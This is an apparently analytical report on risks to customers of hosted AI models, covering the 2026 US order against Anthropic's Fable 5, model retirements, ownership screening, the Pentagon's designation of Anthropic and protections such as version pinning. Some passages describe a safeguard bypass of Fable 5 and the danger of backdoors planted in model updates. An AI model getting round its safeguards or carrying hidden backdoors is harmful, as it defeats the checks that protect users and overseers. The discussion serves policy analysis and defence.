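### The order of 12 June

In June 2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for almost three weeks, with almost no warning to customers. Officials' concerns began with an earlier Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. From April, Anthropic let selected companies use it to repair their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 further organisations, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms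 company that officials suspected of links to China. The additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way past some of the model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to the White House during a call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary.

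The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

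The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign staff at American companies, including Anthropic. American customers, whom the order did not cover, also lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

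Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few organisations could have built much on it. But IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were already using it. The ban also shut out foreign security teams that worked with American partners, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. The same order against a model that customers had relied on for a year would have done far more damage.

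Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic gave no date for restoring Fable 5 to customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and it was still discussing foreign access to Mythos 5 with the government.

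### The arguments over the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the bypass. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. Officials told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and a source who knew the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident.

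Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the one attack demonstration that had worried officials. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the order was disproportionate.

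If these tests are right, foreigners could still obtain everything in the report after Fable 5 was taken offline. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat the tests, whereas the government published no evidence. Officials could fairly reply that the next bypass might expose much more, since Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic itself says that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses. But that argument would justify a lasting ban on every model this capable, and the government lifted its order after Anthropic added one new filter.

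It is also unclear why the government acted only against Anthropic. Just Security notes speculation about a link to the Pentagon's earlier decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which makes a company apply for an export licence immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. How well the law fits depends on what the order was meant to control:

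- **The weights** are the clearest example of a technology that someone could export. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the vendor's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
- **Dangerous replies**, such as instructions for a cyberattack, arguably count as controlled information. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those replies.
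- **Any use of the model** is the hardest to justify. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over a network, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to some such uses.

Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The dispute made little difference to customers because Anthropic complied within hours. The company then sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate.

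### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

Two weeks later, OpenAI's customers had a milder experience. They kept the models they already used, but most had to wait for a better one that a few others already had. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed. About 20 organisations had early access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

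Critics see the two episodes as the start of a licensing system, which the government denies. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official cited an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. Martin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that the order requires federal vetting, but the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The text also states that nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

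That clause protects companies less than it seems to, because it limits only one section of the order and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Export control is one of those powers, so the Commerce Department could demand a licence from Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's wording.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implied threat to every other developer. The think tank often opposes the administration, but critics elsewhere agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its writer predicted an involuntary system when Trump signed the order and thought the events of June had confirmed the prediction. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration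 might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and to the lack of rules from Congress or review by a court.

The critics are probably right about the practical effect. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request and did not want this to become the long-term default. After what had happened to Anthropic, refusing would have been risky. There is less disagreement about whether the government should have such a power. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

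A government testing procedure now exists, but customers still can't read it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House completed its framework for testing new models in August and showed it to selected companies, but did not intend to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a report that the government must now approve developers' lists of early partners. An official again denied this.

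Foreign customers have the most reason to worry, since the June order was based on nationality. Control Risks, a consultancy, expects that a small group of firms could keep reliable access to the best models while others get whatever is left. It sells advice on such risks, but the sequence in which customers regained access to Mythos 5 fits its prediction.

### How vendors retire models

Government orders are rare, but every customer of a hosted model eventually faces a retirement. The vendor announces a date, recommends a replacement and then stops answering requests for the old model. Anthropic says it retires models to free computing power for new ones. It acknowledges that people who value a particular model have to switch and that researchers can no longer repeat their work. It has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and hopes to offer them again one day. That would help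 researchers, but it would come too late for businesses that had already had to switch.

In its help page *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and it usually gives no more than that. Claude 3 Haiku had exactly 60 days, and so does Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic will retire on 22 January 2027. Anthropic also publishes the earliest likely retirement date for most active models, in some cases as late as September 2027, so customers who check these dates have much longer to prepare.

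OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation, and its notice periods vary more. Recent cases from both companies show the range.

| Model | Service | Notice | Withdrawal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | None | 7 August 2025, soon reversed | 0 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | OpenAI's API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
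| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic's API | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| gpt-image-1-mini | OpenAI's API | 2 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 182 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

Google offers both stable and preview models. In its 2025 documentation, it promised at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing a preview model, but two weeks is too short for most businesses to test a replacement. When Google redirects a retired model's name to a newer model, as it did with gemini-3.7-flash, the customer's software keeps running on a model the customer may never have tested. Requests for a retired OpenAI or Anthropic model fail, which is more disruptive but makes the change obvious to the customer.

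Sixty days is enough for a programmer who only has to change a model name, but not for the hospital in the earlier example. Control Risks warns that businesses can't easily switch models, because their instructions, tests and fine-tuning become tailored to one model's quirks.

### The removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from different products at different times. It removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer style and others because they had built routines around it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

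The next removal affected developers. On 18 November OpenAI announced that chatgpt-4o-latest, the version of GPT-4o that followed the one in ChatGPT, would leave its API in February, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI recommended a GPT-5.1 model as the replacement. VentureBeat reported on users' campaign to keep GPT-4o, and on the argument that the campaign was itself a sign of trouble, because the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. The concern was reasonable, since OpenAI had already had to withdraw one GPT-4o update for flattery. But it doesn't apply to a company that used the model to sort invoices and wanted the same results every month.

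OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with 15 days' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers could still use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Users who switched to GPT-5.1 had to switch again when OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT on 11 March.

Developers could still use dated versions of GPT-4o through the API, but that seems to be ending as well. On 30 October 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum complained that the company would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, 76 days later, "without required notice". This is only one user's reading of the terms, and OpenAI may have announced the shutdown somewhat earlier. If the date holds, API customers will have kept GPT-4o more than a year longer than the ChatGPT users who lost it on the day GPT-5 came out.

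### Changed commitments

Vendors also publish promises about how they will build and release models. Customers rely on these promises when they choose a vendor, but the vendor can usually change them without anyone else's agreement.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the model should behave and why. Anthropic uses it in training, so a change to the text can affect the replies of later models. Publishing it did not alter the weights of models already in use, so a customer who had pinned a version would have noticed nothing. Customers can learn from the constitution what Anthropic wants from Claude in general, such as support for human oversight, but they still have to test whether the next version summarises a contract or a discharge letter differently.

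In February Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy to pause the development or release of more capable models if its safeguards were not good enough, whatever other companies did. It argued that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. Customers lost a published standard against which outsiders could have judged Anthropic's later decisions, and one reason to trust models it had not yet built. They had never had a contractual right to a pause, and no model's replies changed as a result.

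The old commitments might not have changed anything in June, because Anthropic considered the Fable 5 bypass minor and, under its own policy, would have decided whether its safeguards were good enough. This is the main weakness of any promise a company makes about itself and also interprets.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made new promises, this time to the government. It will give officials early access to models that are much more capable in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses. It is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is, based on how much new ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the bypass allows, and how easy it is to use and to find. An agreed scale might have settled the June dispute in a day or two. The commitments could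 make sudden withdrawals less likely for customers, but they could also delay new models and give officials a say in the safeguards customers must accept.

### Customer data

Vendors can change what they do with customers' data just as easily. Anthropic did not normally train its models on consumer conversations, but on 28 August 2025 it announced that it would start doing so unless users opted out. The change covered the free, Pro and Max plans, including programming sessions on those accounts. Existing users at first had one month to choose. An in-app notice asked them to accept the new terms, with the switch allowing training already turned on.

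Users who left the training setting on also let Anthropic keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The new rule applied only to new conversations and old ones users reopened. Users could turn the setting off later, but Anthropic could not remove their data from a model it had already trained.

The change did not apply to business customers or developers who used the API. A company could still be affected if its staff used personal accounts for work, because each employee would have made the choice alone, probably by clicking through a notice.

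With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data from the model for 30 days, so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. Its statement did not mention using the data for training. The company admitted that the rule carried "real costs for us with customers". A hospital or law firm whose own rules forbid vendors from keeping any of its text could continue using an older model, but it could use Fable 5 only by accepting the new terms.

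## Screening suppliers by who owns them

Customers learn of a change only after the vendor has decided on it, even if they read every notice. Some governments therefore advise buyers to ask who could give the vendor orders before signing a contract. The usual tool is an assessment of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).

### Australia's two stages

The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Risk Assessment Guidance* sets out a method for medium and large organisations that buy technology. The method begins with a 60-to-90-minute questionnaire that relies on public sources, such as annual reports and sanctions lists.

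1. Does the vendor's ultimate owner come from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK or the US (the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners)? If so, the FOCI questions end here and the buyer checks only ordinary cyber security.
2. Could the owner's home government compel the vendor to hand over private data? Has Australia sanctioned that country or publicly blamed it for a cyberattack? Is there evidence of economic coercion or theft of intellectual property? Has anyone sanctioned the vendor or its parent for corruption? A single yes sends the buyer to question 4.
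3. Does a state hold more than half the shares or have outsized influence over decisions? Do officials or people close to them hold senior posts? Does the vendor have special legal status or unusual state funding? If every answer is no, the FOCI questions end.
4. Does the product connect to the internet or to the buyer's systems, or can third parties reach it? Does the vendor collect unusual amounts of data? A single yes leads to a full assessment.

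Question 4 of the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Vendor review questionnaire template* also covers any sign that the vendor shares data with a foreign army or intelligence service. Almost every hosted model would get a yes here, because customers reach it over a network.

In the full assessment, the buyer weighs the hazard from the owner's country against the access that the product gives. The hazard depends on the country's laws, its record of spying and coercion, and whether other governments have restricted the vendor. The buyer then reads the threat level from a grid, part of which looks like this:

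| Access and control the product gives | Hostile intent unlikely | Possible | Probable | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Very low | Low | Low | High |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Very high |
| Significant | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Extreme | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is Australian and rates hostile intent by the owner's government as "probable". A hosted assistant that reads patients' letters might give the vendor "significant" access, which would make the threat high. If the hospital ran the same weights on its own servers with no outside connection, access would be "limited" and the threat low. These ratings depend on judgement, and a colleague who thought hostile intent only "possible" would rate the threat from the hosted assistant as moderate.

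Finally, the buyer estimates how likely and how damaging sabotage, spying and foreign interference would be, counting an arbitrary suspension of service as sabotage. Depending on the result, the buyer can do nothing, add technical limits, tighten the contract, find additional suppliers, or exclude the vendor.

The method would have flagged Funnull's purchase of polyfill.io, because Funnull was Chinese-run and the guidance uses China's National Intelligence Law as its main example of a law that can force companies to help the state. But SpaceX's purchase of Cursor and Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would both pass at question 1, because the buyers are American. The drug wholesaler that bought the hospital's vendor and then slanted the assistant's advice would also pass if it came from a Five Eyes country.

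### Canada's criteria

Canada has no early exit of this kind. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Supply chain integrity risk assessments* lists the criteria the Canadian government applies to products for its own systems, and suggests them as a baseline for other organisations. The criteria cover ownership as well as the vendor's business practices, its cyber security, flaws in the product and the sensitivity of the work.

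| | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Owner from an allied country | FOCI questions end | Assessment continues |
| State shareholding that counts | More than half, or outsized influence | Any share |
| Board and executives | Officials and people close to them in senior posts | Ties to the armies, spy agencies or governments of hostile countries |
| Commercial pressure | Economic leverage and partnerships | The same, plus reliance on a few clients, suppliers or research partners |
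| New assessment after a sale | Advised after "trigger events", with no mention of sales | No instruction |

An American buyer with a history of breaking regulations would attract attention under Canada's heading for business practices, even though it poses no foreign risk. The Canadian criteria therefore come closer to covering bad owners in general, but they give no formula for combining the answers.

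Neither country requires a new assessment after a sale. Australia's guidance warns that a result describes one point in time and advises buyers to review it whenever their circumstances change. A sale is an obvious reason for a review, but a busy purchasing department might not think to do one or might not hear about the sale.

### Rules for AI models

Some governments have banned a vendor by name instead of relying on a questionnaire. In February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. Taiwan barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek at about the same time. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to exclude AI made by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the investment firm that backs it.

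A ban that names DeepSeek is easy to follow when staff want to install its app, but harder when its weights are inside a product with another name. The ban may also cover two different risks. DeepSeek receives what people type into its own service. When someone else runs a copy of the model on their own computers, the remaining concern is what training left in the weights, such as the political slant that CAISI measured.

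US purchasing terms have moved towards screening by nationality more generally. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause that would limit suppliers to American AI systems and require them to let agencies use those systems for any lawful purpose. The second requirement limits the restrictions any vendor, including an American one, can place on government use. The Pentagon had adopted a similar term in January, when it was already negotiating with Anthropic over the same demand.

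### Vendors that refuse customers

Vendors can also screen their customers. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled from countries where it doesn't sell its models, such as China. The rule covers any company, wherever it operates, if firms from those countries directly or indirectly own more than half of it. Anthropic already refused customers inside China, but foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could still sign up.

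Anthropic gave much the same reason as the Australian guidance, that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, even through subsidiaries abroad. It also feared that these companies would distill Claude to build competing models. Amodei later estimated that the policy cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

A customer can therefore lose access to a model when the customer itself is sold. If a Chinese company bought 51% of a software maker in Singapore, the software maker would lose access to Claude even if its staff and product stayed the same. Everyone who used Claude through that product would lose that access too. The rule would not stop American competitors from distilling a model, as Musk admitted xAI had done with OpenAI's.

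### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Six months later the Pentagon applied a label meant for hostile suppliers to Anthropic itself. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and vetting for such clearances includes a check on foreign ownership. In July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what went wrong.

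In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop the restrictions in its terms for the Pentagon and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

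Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The judge later remarked that using the act would have meant that the company was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

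Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws. The Pentagon then gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude.

Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic's terms gave it a veto over operations and that the company might disable or alter Claude during one. He called the model a black box, controlled by a "hostile party", that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained about Anthropic's statements to the press and about an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

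Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company couldn't change it, shut it down or see the prompts, and could enforce its two limits only through the contract. Each new version was a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before use. The Pentagon was therefore in much the same position as the hospital that runs its own copy of a model.

In court, the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic might interfere during operations and argued instead that the company might poison the next version of Claude. This was a better argument, because blind audits have often missed what researchers planted in a model. But the same argument applies to every vendor, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was that it distrusted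 the company.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two places because each law sends disputes to a different court.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit), two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Final ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
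| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Constitution | Government punished Anthropic for its speech | No violation |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Exclusion stands |

Lin suspended the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that section 3252 covers covert acts by an "adversary", such as sabotage, and not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She wrote that many other technology vendors could also slip something harmful into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. She also found that the Pentagon had not properly considered milder measures. Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here". Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

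The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to pause the designation under the 2018 law. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

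In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the exclusion by reading "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean skilful control of any kind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They differed from Lin on free speech, attributing the exclusion to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than to what it said. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarises this difference.

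Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too strict. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. Their objection has some force, because AI vendors commonly forbid some uses of their models. But a buyer has good reason to avoid a product that may not do what it needs, whatever the seller's motive. The Pentagon could have avoided Claude by ending its own contract, without also keeping Claude out of its contractors' work.

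Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, but he based this on only three major cases since 2018.

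For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and contractors' use of Claude in unrelated work. Some contractors may give up Claude anyway. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that they consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The screening was meant to protect users from disruption, but even before Lin's first order, one partner had replaced Claude in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries.

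### Is the owner a good guide?

Supporters of screening suppliers by owner point out that a clean test result can't rule out hidden behaviour, and that no test can reveal an order a government hasn't given yet. The Australian Department of Home Affairs adds that governments can make vendors act against their own business interests. If so, a foreign vendor's wish to keep its customers protects buyers less than it seems to.

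Critics argue that nationality is a poor guide to this danger. Chinese developers differ in how closely their models follow the government's line, and the US order of June 2026 cut Australians off from a vendor that would have passed Australia's first screening question. Governments can also use screening for purposes other than security. The Australian guidance warns that some governments use arbitrary trade restrictions to express displeasure with another country, and Lin concluded that the Pentagon had used a security label to punish a critic.

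Ownership matters much more for a hosted model than for a downloaded one, because a government can order the host to copy future prompts or shut off the service. The case for banning DeepSeek's own service is therefore stronger than for banning the use of its weights on an isolated computer.

To settle the argument, researchers would need to test whether the owner's nationality predicts harm better than other facts about a vendor, such as its security record or the access it keeps. They could follow a large group of vendors for several years, have testers look for harmful changes without knowing who owns each vendor, and count sudden withdrawals. They would then compare foreign and domestic vendors that were otherwise alike.

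Government orders may be too rare for such a study to detect a difference between foreign and domestic vendors. Suppose that each year one foreign vendor in 200 and one domestic vendor in 1,000 receive a harmful order. Over five years, 100 foreign vendors would receive 2.5 orders on average, and 100 domestic vendors would receive 0.5. In about one in five studies of that size, the foreign vendors would receive no more orders than the domestic ones, even though their risk was five times as high.

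Direct evidence of how vendors respond to orders, such as leaked instructions, court files or testimony from former staff, would probably be more useful. Anthropic publicly refused its own government, sued it and won in one of two courts. If DeepSeek did the same in China and stayed in business, buyers would have much less reason to judge it by its home country's laws.

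## Protections open to users of a model

Screening may help customers avoid a risky vendor, but a vendor that passes can still change its model, terms or owner a month later. Customers can prepare for this with technical measures, such as fixing the version they use or keeping their own copy of the weights, and with protections that depend on contracts or the law.

### Pinning a version

Version pinning protects customers against a vendor putting a different model behind the same name. Customers who use an undated name do not have this protection. On 7 October 2026, for example, OpenAI moved the name chat-latest to a newer model, and programs that used the name began receiving replies from that model.

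Pinning a model version is free, but the pin lasts only until the vendor retires that version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months when it shuts down in January. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months, and the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 nano just over a year. A customer who pins versions should therefore expect to replace a model every year or two.

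The promised notice is not fully reliable either. OpenAI dates its notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to 14 October 2026, only three months before the shutdown, and gives no reason for the shorter period in its list of retirements. This supports the developer's complaint about missing notice. Customers can at least have a program check the shutdown dates OpenAI publishes through its API.

When a model is retired, the fine-tuned models built on it are retired too. After 6 January 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-serve platform or use it to retrain on a successor. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

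Pinning a model version also delays improvements, and it keeps only the weights unchanged. The vendor can still change the filters or the system prompt, as Claude Code's users found in 2026.

### Testing before approval

A private test set is a collection of the customer's own cases with known answers. The customer runs it on every new version before approving it, as the hospital did with its 400 discharge letters. This guards against an update that is better on average but worse at the customer's own work.

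The size of the set determines how small a change it can detect. Suppose the hospital compares two versions on its 200 dangerous drug combinations, case by case. If neither version is really better, each case on which they differ is equally likely to favour the old or the new one. The chance that six such cases all favour the same version is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3%

If the new version misses six combinations that the old one caught, and catches no extra ones, the hospital can be fairly confident that the new version is worse. If it misses only three, the evidence is weak, because two equally good versions would differ in such a one-sided way 25% of the time. Even so, three missed warnings could matter a great deal to patients. With a larger test set, the hospital could detect smaller changes, but the pharmacists would need more time to prepare it.

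A test also misses changes it doesn't measure. The hospital's letters would not have revealed the new owner's instruction to name its own drugs first. To detect that, the pharmacists would have to use letters for which several drugs are equally suitable and count how often the assistant named each supplier's products.

Keeping test questions private makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass. But customers of a hosted model have to send the vendor their questions, so they rely on its data terms to keep them private. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that organisations must protect their reference data, because a comparison with tampered data is worthless.

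Customers should also keep their tests outside the vendor's tools. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would close its tool for running such tests and a feature that stored customers' prompts. Customers who relied on both had to move their tests and prompts by that date, less than two weeks before OpenAI was due to retire GPT-5.

Once a version passes its tests, the organisation can add it to a registry of approved models, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. A useful entry would also record the host, the settings and the application's instructions, since a change to any of these can make the test result outdated. If the organisation's software blocks calls to models outside the registry, staff can't start using an untested version by accident. The vendor can still change the model behind an approved name. Approvals also take time, and staff may be tempted to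 skip the tests when a retirement date is close.

### Checksums, signatures and AIBOMs

Customers who download a model can check that nobody has changed the file. They record its checksum when they approve it and confirm that the checksum still matches before each use. Keeping their own record is safer than relying on the download page, because an intruder who controls the page could replace both the file and the checksum. For extra protection, the developer can sign the file digitally with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it.

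These checks take little effort, and they would stop a stranger who took over an abandoned account on Hugging Face from passing off different files as the original model. But they don't show that the model was sound to begin with. To catch earlier tampering, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing each copy saved during training and verifying it before the next stage, because poorly protected storage could let an insider alter the weights. None of these measures restrains the model's owner, which can sign whatever it trains. Customers of a hosted model never receive the file, so they can't check it.

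An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the models, data and software used to build a system. For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to record each source's version, origin and checksum, and how they processed it. An AIBOM doesn't prevent any change, but when a vendor changes hands, a hospital with an AIBOM for each of its products can look up which ones use that vendor's models instead of writing to every supplier.

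The supplier usually writes the AIBOM, so its accuracy depends on the supplier's honesty, and the first unannounced change makes it outdated. It may also omit the owners of the companies it lists. A customer worried about ownership would have to add that information and keep it up to date.

### A second supplier

A backup supplier is the main protection against losing a model altogether, whether through retirement, a dispute between companies or a government order. It also gives the customer some bargaining power when the price rises.

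Most of the work of switching to another model comes from what customers have built around the current one. The newsletter article *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows as things a programming team must be able to take with it.

Most evidence on how much work it takes to switch comes from cloud services in general. WIK-Consult's *Classification of Data Processing Services for the Purposes of Switching Providers*, a study for Germany's network regulator, drew on interviews with cloud providers and customers. They said that replacing a single service was generally feasible for basic infrastructure, such as rented computers, but harder for platforms and hardest for finished software. They said this was because customers configure finished software more heavily and it follows fewer common standards. The law firm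 Heuking (2026) considers 30 days realistic for simple services but not for complex ones. Neither source measured the hours needed to replace one language model with another, or counted how many organisations pin versions, retest them or keep a working backup.

An organisation can estimate whether a backup is worth maintaining. Suppose the hospital expects to lose its model at short notice once in ten years. It would then go five months without its assistant if it had no backup, or two weeks if it had a tested one. The backup would prevent about four and a half months of lost service per decade, or roughly two weeks a year. If keeping the backup ready took a pharmacist ten days a year, it would be worthwhile for an assistant that saves several people's time, but probably not for one that only a few doctors use.

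A backup fails if the same event removes both suppliers. A single US order could cover two American vendors. Two competing applications may also run on the same model, which their AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) should show. *Digitale autonomie*, a joint publication by the Dutch regulators ACM, AFM, AP and DNB, recommends that organisations have EU-based fallbacks for data and critical software and hold their own encryption keys.

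### Running the weights yourself

Users' strongest technical protection is to run an open-weight model on their own computers, where a new owner of the vendor can't alter it, switch it off or see their data. An order like the one against Fable 5 could not remove a model that users had already downloaded, although a government could make using it illegal.

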